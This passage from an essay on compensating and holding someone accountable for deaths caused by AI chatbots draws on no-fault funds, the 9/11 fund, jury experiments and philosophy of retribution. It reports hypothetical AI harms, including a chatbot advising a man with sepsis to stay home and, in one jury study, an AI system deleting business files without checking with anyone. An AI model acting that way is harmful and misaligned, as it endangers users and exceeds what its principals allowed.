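One solution would be to list dangerous advice instead of products. For example, an entry might cover anyone who described signs of sepsis to a health chatbot, was advised to stay at home, and died of sepsis within three days. That entry would remain useful however often the company changed its software, because doctors' knowledge of sepsis changes much more slowly. The record of the conversation would usually prove what the chatbot had said. Such a list would work best for emergencies in which doctors agree about what to do. It would be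 much less useful for someone who slowly became more depressed over months of conversation, because no single reply might stand out as dangerous.

Without a suitable entry, the family would have to prove causation. Suppose 100 people in the father's condition stayed at home and died, and prompt treatment would have saved 70 of them. If the fund pays whenever hospital treatment would more likely than not have saved the person, it pays all 100 families, including 30 whose relative would have died anyway. If treatment would have saved only 40 of the 100, the fund pays none of the families. It could avoid this all-or-nothing result by paying each family in proportion to the chance of survival their relative lost because of the advice. In the second case, all 100 families would then receive 40% of the full amount.

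Whoever writes a table entry makes a similar choice in advance. They accept paying some families whose relative the chatbot did not kill, so that the others do not have to prove that it caused the death, which nobody can know. HRSA acknowledges that injuries appear in the vaccine table for reasons of policy as well as science.

Another US fund shows how badly compensation can work without an injury table. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program covers vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, including Covid-19 vaccines, for which it has no injury table. Government staff decide claims without a hearing, and applicants pay for their own lawyers and cannot appeal to a court. By June 2026, the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 of them eligible, fewer than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

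Many of the rejected claims may have been unfounded or lacked medical records, so the low rate does not prove that the staff were unfair. It is still a warning for anyone who would give up a right to sue in exchange for an AI fund. People who have claimed from this programme usually cannot sue the manufacturer afterwards. If an AI fund worked the same way, the daughter could be refused payment and also be unable to sue the company.

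## What people still seek once compensation is available

Suppose a fund pays the daughter promptly and generously, and she still writes to the company to ask why it released the chatbot. She can't be doing it for the money. Her motives would be harder to judge if she had sued. A court can offer her little except damages, so even if she said the lawsuit wasn't about money, a sceptic could point out that she was asking for money.

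No-fault schemes come closest to testing whether people want accountability for reasons other than compensation. They pay injured people whether or not anyone was to blame, so people who still seek accountability want it for some other reason. That reason may be to protect others, so the test is better at separating accountability from compensation than from safety.

### Complaints that bring no money

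Patients in New Zealand can claim from the accident scheme and also complain to a separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner. The Commissioner can investigate, arrange mediation and refer cases for possible disciplinary proceedings, but does not award damages.

Scoop's *Complaints inspired by concern for future patients* describes research by Marie Bismark on what these complainants want. Bismark and three colleagues collected the complaints about public hospital care in 1998 and identified 254 in which medical care had injured the patient. In 154 cases, the letter was clear enough to classify what the writer wanted. Some letters asked for several things, so the main shares add up to more than 100%.

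| What the letter asked for | Share of 154 letters |
|---|---|
| Action to protect future patients | 50% |
| – changes to the system | 45% |
| – a review of the clinician's competence | 6% |
| Better communication | 40% |
| – an explanation | 34% |
| – an apology or acceptance of responsibility | 10% |
| Compensation | 18% |
| Discipline or punishment | 12% |

Only about a quarter of the complainants (65 of 254) also claimed compensation from the accident scheme. But money still mattered to some, since 18% of the letters mentioned compensation, which the Commissioner could not award.

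A third of the people who only complained were writing about a death, compared with 4% of those who claimed compensation. Many bereaved families had almost nothing to claim, because the scheme paid little more than funeral expenses for a death unless the dead person had been earning and had dependants. We therefore can't conclude that grieving families care little about money, since we don't know what they would have done if the scheme had offered them a large sum.

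Of 48 complainants who had lost a relative or friend, 28 wanted to protect others, and only four wanted the clinician punished. Among the families of injured babies and children, 12 of 20 asked for an explanation, twice the rate among other complainants. One mother, whose son had died of liver failure caused by a drug, said she needed answers to come to terms with his death. Many of those who wanted an explanation wondered whether they could have prevented the harm themselves. A private answer to that question would not protect future patients, so these requests are the clearest sign in the letters that people want something besides money and safety.

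### Protecting the next patient

Half of the letters demanded changes to improve safety, but some of their writers may have wanted more than the changes themselves. Scoop quotes a woman whose mother died of undiagnosed liver cancer. She hoped that others would learn from the case and added, "I miss my mum immensely and do this in her memory".

Suppose the hospital had corrected the fault a week before her letter arrived, because of another patient's case. Future patients would be as safe as if she had brought about the change, so if safety was all she wanted, the news should satisfy her completely. If it disappoints her, she may have wanted her mother's death to be the reason for the change, so that some good came of it. Or she may have wanted the change as proof, more convincing than a sympathetic letter, that the hospital took the death seriously.

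It is unclear from the letters how many people would have been disappointed. It would be condescending to assume they were all really asking for recognition, since many people care about strangers. In judging what accountability is worth apart from safety, it seems best to give these requests little weight and rely mainly on the 40% of letters whose writers asked for better communication.

Those 254 letters of complaint represent about one in 200 of the more than 50,000 patients injured by their care in New Zealand hospitals in 1998. Some of the others probably never knew that their treatment had injured them. Some may have had a good explanation from their doctor, and others may have been too ill to write. We can't tell from their silence whether they were indifferent or wanted the same things as the complainants.

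Complaining also costs little. A letter shows that its writer wants an answer, but not how much she would sacrifice to get one.

### The September 11 fund

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund to compensate people injured in the attacks and the families of those killed. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran it, and the law barred him from considering whether anyone was liable. Families who took the money gave up their right to sue the airlines, the airport security firms and others who might share the blame, so going to court meant turning down a substantial payment.

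Feinberg, Biros and colleagues (2004) state in the *Final Report of the Special Master* that 97% of bereaved families accepted compensation from the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. The fund paid the families of 2,880 people who died, and the average award was more than $2 million. Few families seem to have wanted accountability enough to turn down the money.

In *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), the law professor Gillian Hadfield reports that the families felt they were giving up information about what had happened, a public finding about who was responsible, and a part in making sure that the right changes followed. Hadfield surveyed and talked to more than 150 victims and relatives, according to Craig's *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (2008). Only a quarter of those surveyed thought the terrorists bore more than half of the responsibility. Many also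 blamed airport security firms and American intelligence agencies.

More than half of those who chose the fund told Hadfield that the decision had been difficult. Nearly half of all claims arrived in the last month of a two-year window. One respondent believed that the families got money "because they didn't want us to sue". People chose the fund mainly to avoid the emotional distress of a lawsuit, and secondarily for reasons such as how soon the money would arrive.

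Some families had barely any choice between taking compensation and suing. A mediator's blog post, *When families lose a loved one* (2008), quotes Hadfield's description of people who needed money immediately, particularly women with children, the poor and the injured. Silsby's *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008) reports that even people who wanted to sue found few lawyers who would take their cases.

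*Victim Compensation Funds and Tort Litigation Following Incidents of Mass Violence* (Heaton, Waggoner and Morikawa, 2015) reports that 25% of Hadfield's respondents who chose the fund were later unsure they had made the right decision, and 10% regretted it. A separate survey by Brian Bornstein and Susan Poser found similar results, with 29% unsure and 7% regretful. Nearly everyone chose the fund, but about a third had doubts about that choice.

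People may not describe their motives accurately, though. In *Fear and Accountability at the End of an Era*, a reply to Hadfield, Hirsch (2008) points out that Americans tend to avoid talking about compensation for a death. In East Africa, where people routinely give money to the bereaved, victims of the 1998 bombings of two American embassies asked for help openly. Hirsch, who survived one of those bombings, also thinks survivors may fear that they are not doing enough to honour the dead. A long lawsuit can then show how much they are willing to bear. On that account, suing is worthwhile partly because it is a burden, and survivors do it for the person who died.

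### What the families who sued got

After the 9/11 attacks, relatives and survivors brought 95 lawsuits on behalf of 96 victims, and no case reached trial. The judge, Alvin Hellerstein, said of the families who settled, "They decided they'd take money rather than get information" (*Judge in 9/11 suits feels no regret*, New York Times, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser).

Some families who sued over 9/11 got part of what they wanted from meetings held before they settled. SecurityInfoWatch's *Half-billion dollars settles 9/11 lawsuits* (2009) reports that these face-to-face meetings with representatives of the airlines or security firms were crucial to resolving at least 30 of the lawsuits. The court's mediator, Sheila Birnbaum, had noticed that many families wanted to describe the person they had lost and hear condolences from the airline, while others wanted to tell the airlines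 how angry they were. After the meetings, many families were able to start discussing money. Describing a dead relative to an airline does not make flying safer, so these meetings are better evidence of the value of accountability apart from safety than the demands for reform are.

Some families also learned things that mattered only to them, although Kenneth Feinberg told people who sued that "A courtroom is not where you will get answers". Mike Low discovered through his lawsuit that his daughter Sara, a flight attendant on the first plane to hit the World Trade Center, had passed on the hijackers' seat numbers before she died. He called this a gift the family would otherwise have lost forever. He did not get a public finding, and when he settled in 2010 he felt there had been "so little accountability or justice". Secrecy orders kept the public from seeing much of the evidence the families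 had gathered.

Hellerstein's remark describes these families' final decision more fairly than their original one. A family that settled after years of litigation gave up only what a trial could still add. The family of Mark Bavis, a passenger on the second plane, held out until 2011 and settled after a late ruling that, in their view, gutted their case. By then they had less to gain from a trial.

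### Putting a price on accountability

A family that turns down guaranteed money to sue reveals something about how much it values accountability. With some invented figures, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The fund offers the family $2 million.
2. If it sues, it has a 60% chance of winning $2.5 million, which is worth $1.5 million on average.
3. Suing costs $300,000 whether it wins or loses, so the lawsuit is worth $1.2 million on average.
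4. By suing, the family gives up $800,000 on average.

If the family sues anyway, and values an uncertain sum of money at its average, then the lawsuit must be worth at least $800,000 to it in other ways. This minimum is F − (pS − c), where F is the fund's offer, S is what the family would receive if it won, p is its chance of winning and c is the cost of suing.

A family that takes the fund's money shows only that it values those other benefits, minus the distress of a lawsuit, at no more than $800,000. A family that valued a public finding at $500,000 could still sensibly take the money. The 97% who accepted could therefore include many people who badly wanted answers.

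The calculation also treats the other benefits as certain, which is reasonable for families who want to question the airline under oath. A family that cares only about a verdict in its favour has a 60% chance of getting one, so the verdict would have to be worth at least $1.33 million to justify suing.

Families may also misjudge their chances. A family that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning will value the lawsuit at $1.95 million, so it needs only $50,000 worth of other reasons to sue. An observer who knows that the real chance is 60% will conclude that the family values accountability at $800,000 or more, but the family may just be overconfident.

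A taste for risk has a similar effect. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) describes the common tendency to take excessive risks to avoid a certain loss. A family that believes it is owed $2.5 million may see the fund's $2 million as a certain loss of half a million, and gamble on a lawsuit to avoid it. A family that sees the same $2 million as a gain will probably accept it. If that family sues anyway, it must value accountability more than the basic calculation suggests.

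| The family's situation | What the lawsuit is worth to it in money | Least it must value the other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Judges its chances correctly and is neutral about risk | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| Wrongly believes it has a 90% chance | $1.95 million | $50,000 |
| Likes risk, and finds the lawsuit as attractive as a certain $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| Dislikes risk, and would swap the lawsuit for a certain $900,000 | $900,000 | $1.1 million |
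| Would win $5 million instead of $2.5 million | $2.7 million | Nothing |

History News Network's *Value of Suing Over 9-11 Deaths Is Still Unsettled* reports that 93 of the 96 lawsuits over 9/11 deaths had settled for an average of $5 million, more than twice the victim compensation fund's average payment. Families who expected that much may have sued for the money alone.

We can't conclude that they did. Courthouse News reports that some families stayed out of the fund because it deducted life insurance payouts, or because the person who died had earned a lot. Their lawsuits would have been worth more than average. According to NYU Law's *9/11 mediator Sheila Birnbaum '65 settles 92 of 95 cases*, Birnbaum thought that the families who sued "probably" did better, but that nobody could tell whether people in similar situations had. Hadfield surveyed only ten of those who sued, too few to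 analyse statistically. We can't use the formula to interpret these families' refusal of money because we don't know what they expected.

### Full payment in an experiment

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by varying the money directly. Heaton and colleagues asked 1,558 American adults to imagine that a gunman had injured a friend or relative at a concert, and to say whether they would advise that person to sue. They assigned people at random to different versions of the story. When the victim had lost $5,000 in medical costs and wages and there was no fund, 85% advised suing. When a fund had repaid the whole $5,000, and the victim could keep that payment and still sue, 51.5% advised suing.

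Money changed the advice of about a third of the participants. Of the others, about four in five would sue the gunman and three in five the security company, whether or not a fund had paid. This suggests that compensation can make people less inclined to go to court without changing whom they blame.

Not all of the 51.5% who favoured suing wanted accountability. Some worried about medical problems that might appear later, and the fund had paid nothing for pain. But in every version, at least 60% of those who favoured suing and explained why mentioned holding someone responsible or punishing them. By a rough estimate, that would be three in ten of all the people who read that the victim had been fully repaid, including some who hoped a lawsuit would make venues improve their security.

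The participants also gave up nothing by offering this advice. Heaton and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose differently in a real crisis. Very few September 11 families sued when they had to give up their payment to do so, which suggests how different real choices may be.

### What a claim can do to the claimant

The families who feared the distress of a lawsuit had some reason to. O'Donnell, Grant and colleagues (2015) note in *Compensation Seeking and Disability After Injury* that people who claim compensation after an injury tend to have worse health than those who don't. If claiming is itself a cause, the daughter could harm her health by seeking accountability.

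The best-known evidence comes from the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. People injured on its roads could seek damages for pain and suffering until 1 January 1995, when the province switched to a no-fault system without such payments. Cassidy and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering*, studied 7,462 people who claimed for whiplash, a neck injury common in car crashes, in the six months before the change or the year after it.

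| Period | Whiplash claims per 100,000 people | Median time to close a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Last six months of the old system | 417 | 433 days |
| First six months of no-fault | 302 | 194 days |
| Second six months of no-fault | 296 | 203 days |

Cassidy and colleagues concluded that removing these payments was associated with fewer whiplash injuries and better recovery. They measured recovery by how soon claims closed, which reflects health to some extent, since people with more severe pain took longer to close their claims in both systems. But someone in the same pain might close a claim sooner under no-fault, because keeping it open no longer helps to win damages. The number of claims may also have fallen because people with mild injuries stopped claiming.

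Several things also changed at once. Claimants lost payments for pain but gained immediate access to treatment. *Insurance Research and Medical Ethics* (2002) points out that the new system allowed almost no lawsuits. It is therefore impossible to tell whether people did better because they no longer had to prove fault, because they had less money to gain from staying ill, or because they got treatment sooner. There was also no second province for comparison.

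*Do Compensation Processes Impair Mental Health?* (Elbers et al., 2013) combined studies that followed injured people over time. The mental health of people involved in compensation claims improved less than that of people who weren't. Claimants had also been in worse mental health at the start. Greater distress after an accident, or anger at whoever caused it, may make people both more likely to claim and slower to recover.

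Claiming compensation is also different from pursuing fault. Gabbe and colleagues followed orthopaedic patients after road accidents in a place with no-fault insurance, where claimants didn't have to prove that anyone was to blame. Patients entitled to compensation were more likely to report serious disability a year later than those who were not, even after adjusting for differences such as age and severity of injury. The forms, medical assessments and delays of any claims process may be hard on people, or the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

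The evidence that blaming someone makes people ill is weak, but years of litigation would probably be bad for a grieving daughter. That is a reason to offer her an easier way to get answers. Hadfield suggests letting people take a fund's money without giving up the right to sue, or creating a separate forum that has a lawsuit's essential powers in simpler form. A fund for AI harms could pay the daughter first and then let her question the people who released the chatbot, with penalties if they refused to answer. She could stop whenever it became too much and still keep the money.

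## Blame when the AI system seems to be the culprit

After questioning the people who released the chatbot, the daughter may decide that none of them did anything terrible. But the chatbot still told her father to stay at home, and she may want it punished. Punishing software may achieve nothing, though, and punishing a person would be unfair if the company was careful.

### The retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), describes a mismatch between people's wish to punish someone for a harm and the absence of anyone who deserves it. Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, thinks that strict liability or an insurance fund could make sure victims get paid. Neither would give them a culprit. The argument has six steps:

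1. When something causes a serious harm, people want to punish it, or whoever is responsible for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. In many cases neither will deserve it.
5. When people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
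6. So the spread of robots will produce retribution gaps.

For the first step, Danaher cites evidence that people readily see intention behind events, punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and fit the penalty to how blameworthy the offender seems. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, object that the evidence is mixed, because other research explains punishment by its social benefits. The argument can still hold, because it only requires that many people want a culprit, whatever the reason. Baron and Ritov's participants seemed to want one when they kept a penalty that could not prevent anything.

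The second step holds even if robots are safer than people. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and the self-driving cars that replace them kill 500. Deaths fall by half, but the number caused by machines rises from zero to 500 a year.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were reckless about it or were grossly negligent. He doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions this requires. Their makers do, but Danaher agrees with Matthias that the makers may not foresee what a learning system does, and a large team would share any remaining blame.

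Danaher's standard makes the retribution gap wider than the responsibility gap Matthias described. Neither gap arises in the case of the careless chatbot company, because its executives were reckless, while the careful company's case involves both. But if an engineer had forgotten to repeat a safety test after an update, the company would have been negligent and would owe damages, even though nobody would deserve punishment.

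A retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, might say that the fifth step describes nothing bad, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped a punishment they deserved. Danaher agrees, but worries about what people will do when they cannot find a culprit.

Danaher predicts that some of them will find scapegoats. Courts might stretch the idea of gross negligence to reach programmers who did nothing seriously wrong, or companies might shift blame onto their machines. In studies he cites, people held a robot more responsible the more human it looked, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A company that wanted people to blame its chatbot could therefore give it a human face and have it explain little.

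Danaher also predicts that people may lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves if courts keep telling them that nobody deserves punishment. That prediction relies on research by Paul Robinson and colleagues, who think most people share fairly fixed intuitions about who deserves what. Their critics think these intuitions vary between cultures and can change. If the critics are right, people might instead come to care less about retribution after repeated cases without a culprit, which is Danaher's third prediction.

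There is little direct evidence for either outcome. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Some may have been taking revenge on the nearest machines, but others may just have disliked having the vans on their streets.

One proposed solution borrows the military idea of command responsibility. Senior managers would know in advance that they would answer for whatever their robots did. As a warning, Danaher cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Punishment would be less surprising to managers who knew the rule in advance, but those who had been careful would still not be guilty.

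### Punishing the machine itself

In 2018, the law professor Christina Mulligan suggested that victims may need to see the robot itself punished. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) quotes the main reason, that people cannot choose what will satisfy them. If a robot seems to have caused their suffering, watching a court punish its developer may give them no satisfaction.

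Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to a harm caused by AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. This gap can arise even where Danaher's does not. In the careless version of the case, a court could imprison the executive who ignored the test results, and the daughter might still feel it had punished the wrong party.

It is hard to say what punishing a chatbot would involve. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed deleting a program as the counterpart of the death penalty, and putting it to work for the public as the counterpart of community service. Ungless and colleagues point out that people may not regard deletion as harmful, and so may not accept it as punishment.

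The daughter's case gives another reason for doubt. The company had already withdrawn its chatbot when she wrote to it, so if she only needed the chatbot gone, she would already have been satisfied. Mulligan could reply that a company retiring a product for its own reasons is very different from a court ordering its deletion because a man died. That is plausible, but it suggests that the court's statement about the death is what matters. The court could make the same statement in a judgment against the company, provided the company had done something wrong.

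The experiments on revenge are also discouraging, because victims were most satisfied when the offender understood the message and changed. A chatbot's confession would be no better evidence that it had done so than its apology would.

People may still punish machines on impulse. In a study by Ferdig and Mishra, which Ungless and colleagues describe, participants believed a computer had cheated them when dividing some money. They gave up part of their own share to reduce the computer's, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. If the daughter felt the same impulse and a court acted on it, she might soon find the punishment pointless.

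Punishing the machine could also shield the company. Ungless and colleagues cite Joanna Bryson and co-authors, who warn that companies could use an AI system's legal status to shift responsibility onto it. The daughter would then see the chatbot condemned while the people who released it avoided her questions.

### What people say about punishing AI

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about an imaginary offence in medicine or war. Depending on the version, the offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or alone. The table shows participants' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

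| Participants' judgement | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible the offender was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much they wanted to punish the offender | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware the offender was of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines, though less than they wanted to punish humans, and some wanted no punishment at all. On a scale from −2 to 2, they tended to deny that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They were more inclined to think the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own anything a court could take away.

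In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants who thought punishment would reform the machine did not want to punish it any more than the others did, whereas those who expected deterrence or retribution wanted more punishment. These results are evidence against the researchers' own suggestion that people's real aim may be to reform the machine.

Reform would mostly benefit future users anyway, so we can set it aside when future safety is held fixed. That leaves participants' wish to punish, though most did not expect punishment to achieve retribution. They may have wanted to mark the act as wrong, which Ungless and colleagues consider a real function of punishing AI. Or they may have answered each question separately without noticing the conflict. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

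Kneer and Christen tested whether people in the United States, Japan and Germany react similarly. Their 307 participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory. The pilot instead drops a bomb on soldiers who are surrendering. Depending on the version, the pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. In all three countries, they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but they did not dismiss the idea that a machine could be responsible. American and German participants rated the AI pilot's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, while the Japanese average was close to the midpoint.

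People held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI pilot than when he had sent a human one. As a result, the average responsibility assigned to the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions. When people held the pilot less responsible because it was a machine, they seem to have made up the difference by blaming its commander more.

Participants blamed the general more when he sent the AI than when he sent a human pilot. Kneer and Christen's conclusion that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems is therefore misleading as a summary of how participants judged him. He did escape some blame in one sense, because they held him less responsible for the AI's bombing than they held the human pilot for his own.

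This supports Danaher's claim that people keep looking for someone to hold responsible. However, Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, and used a single story about a deliberate war crime. People may blame a chatbot less for failing to recognise sepsis, because that failure is not deliberate.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Jurors in a real lawsuit cannot assign fault to an AI system, because the law does not treat it as a person. If they blame it anyway, they have to shift that blame to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigated who receives it by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors.

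Each participant read two of four cases in which someone's use of an AI system contributed to another person's loss of $100,000. In one case, an author emails an unpublished novel to a few friends, and one of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system and asks for feedback. The AI company trains the system on the novel, strangers later obtain long excerpts from the system, and the author's publisher cancels a $100,000 deal.

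Participants first learned a simplified legal test. A party is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Finally, the researchers told them that the AI system could not bear any fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

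Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. One gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted business files "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. This tendency had little to do with seeing AI as humanlike. Participants who thought that everyday AI systems could plan or feel pain assigned hardly any more fault to the system than the others.

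Those 69 people and a few others gave 97 answers that blamed the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the system's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Their estimate of how often this happened depends on where they think the share should have gone:

- If the company should take all of it, as an employer takes on the fault of an employee, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers (73%).
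- If everyone's share should grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This calculation leaves out two answers that had put all the fault on the AI system, because there were no other shares to scale up.

American courts often use the second method when one defendant is bankrupt. If the AI system had a share of *a*% and another party had *s*%, that party's new share is 100*s* ÷ (100 − *a*) percent.

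Three participants happened to start with the same division of fault for the leaked novel: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. They then reassigned the AI system's 15% in different ways. The dollar amounts below assume that the author's award is reduced by his share of the fault and that each defendant pays only its own share.

| Second answer | Author's fault | Company's fault | Editor's fault | Author's award | What he collects if the editor has no money |
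|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 points go to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Author and editor gain, company falls | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The second row counts as leakage only if the company should have taken the whole share, while the third counts under either method. In some American states, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so the author would get no money there in any of the three rows.

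The lower estimate is better evidence that people turn against victims and users, because the higher one includes people who kept everyone's relative shares the same. The author, though, considers even proportional scaling harmful. No one divided the fault twice with the AI system still available to blame, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering their first answer. Real jurors also discuss a case together and never assign an AI system a share.

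The daughter would be even more exposed than the author. Her father was both the user and the victim, so any blame shifted to him would reduce his family's award. The company's lawyers could point out that he ignored a general warning to see a doctor. In another of the four cases, a man with a kidney condition ignores such a warning in an AI-written diet plan and fasts on a friend's advice. Participants assigned him 64% of the fault on average, and many states award nothing to victims who bear that much. Her father's position is stronger because he did what the chatbot told him.

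Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless companies and users, so the victim could collect the whole award from either. The author would receive $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 in the three rows, even if the editor had no money. This protects victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

A court could also treat the AI system like an employee. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together. With a chatbot, the court would have to ask jurors for the chatbot's share of the fault and then charge that share to the company. Jurors who felt the machine was to blame could then say so without reducing the victim's compensation.

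### Blaming the nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers from some of the blame.

The best-known example is the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

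Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, since watching the road was the whole job, so the complaint has to be that the blame was out of proportion. Few people can watch a machine work properly for hours and stay ready for the one moment when it doesn't, and Uber chose to rely on someone doing that alone. Perhaps nobody at Uber committed a crime. But if the prosecution satisfied people who wanted a culprit, it may also have made them less curious about Uber's decisions.

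A hospital that uses AI could easily create the same situation. A junior doctor who follows a bad recommendation is much easier to identify and discipline than anyone at the company that built the system. When a company sells a chatbot directly to the public, the nearest person to blame is the patient.

### Reasons to resist the wish to blame

If blame falls so often on the wrong people, perhaps the law should not try to satisfy the wish for it. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld, whom Gogoshin cites, offers a debunking argument, meaning one that undermines a belief by explaining where it comes from. It runs roughly as follows:

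1. Anger at a wrong makes punishment seem right in itself, whatever it achieves.
2. People evolved to react this way because punishment had useful effects, such as discouraging wrongs and keeping groups working together.
3. They would therefore react this way whether or not punishment is right in itself.
4. So the reaction is no evidence that it is.

This argument seriously challenges the view that accountability has value apart from safety. The daughter may be certain that someone should suffer for her father's death even if it makes nobody safer. According to the argument, she feels this way because the feeling made her ancestors safer.

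A critic could reply that evolution may also explain why people care about fairness or love their children, yet few would conclude that fairness and parental love have no value of their own. The argument also leaves open whether retribution has some other justification. And Danaher could accept all four steps, because people may stay just as angry even when they can't defend their anger.

Kraaijeveld responds to that last point by arguing that people can learn to control these reactions, much as they can work on unconscious prejudices. They might practise reminding themselves that retribution is out of place when a robot has caused harm and nobody is to blame. That seems reasonable to ask of a newspaper reader or a legislator, but it is much more to ask of someone whose father has just died.

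Gogoshin's doubts extend to blame in general. Some philosophers deny that anyone ever deserves blame simply for having acted wrongly, because nobody has the necessary control over their character and circumstances. Gogoshin does not commit to this theory, but shares these philosophers' criticism that people are routinely blamed for things they could not control. On this view, the system of blame already works badly, so it is a mistake to worry that AI will damage it.

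Many of Gogoshin's objections to blame concern its effect on future behaviour. For example, blame can make people with addictions less likely to change and teach people to avoid criticism instead of avoiding harm. These are good reasons against blaming people in practice, but they don't apply once future safety is held fixed. The remaining objection is that blame is often unfair, because it falls hardest on disadvantaged people, who are also least able to make up for what they did. This is a good reason to be wary of prosecuting a test driver, but a much weaker reason to be lenient with a large AI company.

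Gogoshin also admits that someone who has done grave and malicious harm cannot simply "get away with it", and thinks that justice is possible without retribution and even without punishment. The sceptic therefore needs some other way to show that the harm mattered.

Two further papers argue that responsibility gaps can be good. Danaher returned to the subject in 2022 with an argument about tragic choices, in which every option leaves someone badly wronged or harmed. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for life whichever patient gets it. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to live with that guilt.

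Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps can be welcome even when nobody faces a tragic choice or would feel any guilt. They think it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, whether or not the person suffers for it. If a nurse had carelessly given the daughter's father the fatal advice, he would have died and the nurse would be guilty of a serious wrong. If a carefully tested chatbot had given the same advice, he would still have died, but nobody would be guilty of killing him.

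Both arguments identify a real benefit, but it goes to the person who would otherwise have made the decision. The daughter loses someone who could have regretted the death and tried to make amends. The benefit also disappears if the company was wrong to hand the decision to a machine, because then someone is guilty. And a company has an incentive to exaggerate how little its staff could have known, so it should not decide whether a gap exists.

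### Accountability without a culprit

Even if all these arguments succeed, the company may still have to pay. Strict liability, no-fault funds, and a rule that charges the chatbot's share of the fault to the company do not depend on anyone deserving to suffer.

The duty to explain also remains, since Gogoshin's scepticism does not extend to explanation, apology or repair. The arguments in favour of gaps count somewhat against this duty, because a developer who has to face the daughter takes on part of the burden that the machine was supposed to remove. But a painful meeting is a much smaller burden than guilt for a death.

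The debunking argument challenges the claim that the careless company's managers deserve to suffer. Without making that claim, a court can still condemn the company in a weaker sense, by publicly finding that it wronged the man. A sceptic about blame might prefer the court to express sorrow instead of resentment, but could accept its findings about what the company knew and should have done.

An explanation may matter even more if people should restrain their wish to blame. The daughter has no reason to stop looking for a culprit until she knows whether there is one. If someone asks her to set her anger aside before an independent investigation has examined what the company knew, she may forgive a careless company, mistakenly believing it took proper care.

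## What has followed real harms from AI and automated systems

Volunteers have recorded more than a thousand incidents in which AI or automated systems allegedly harmed someone. Researchers have gone through these records to see who paid, apologised or explained. The records contain little about what the people harmed thought of these responses. The best evidence on that comes from recent lawsuits over chatbots and from two older scandals involving simpler software.

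### A thousand incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. They read 200 incidents closely, listed ten kinds of response, and grouped these under four aims. One incident can appear in several rows of the table.

| Response | Share of 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% |
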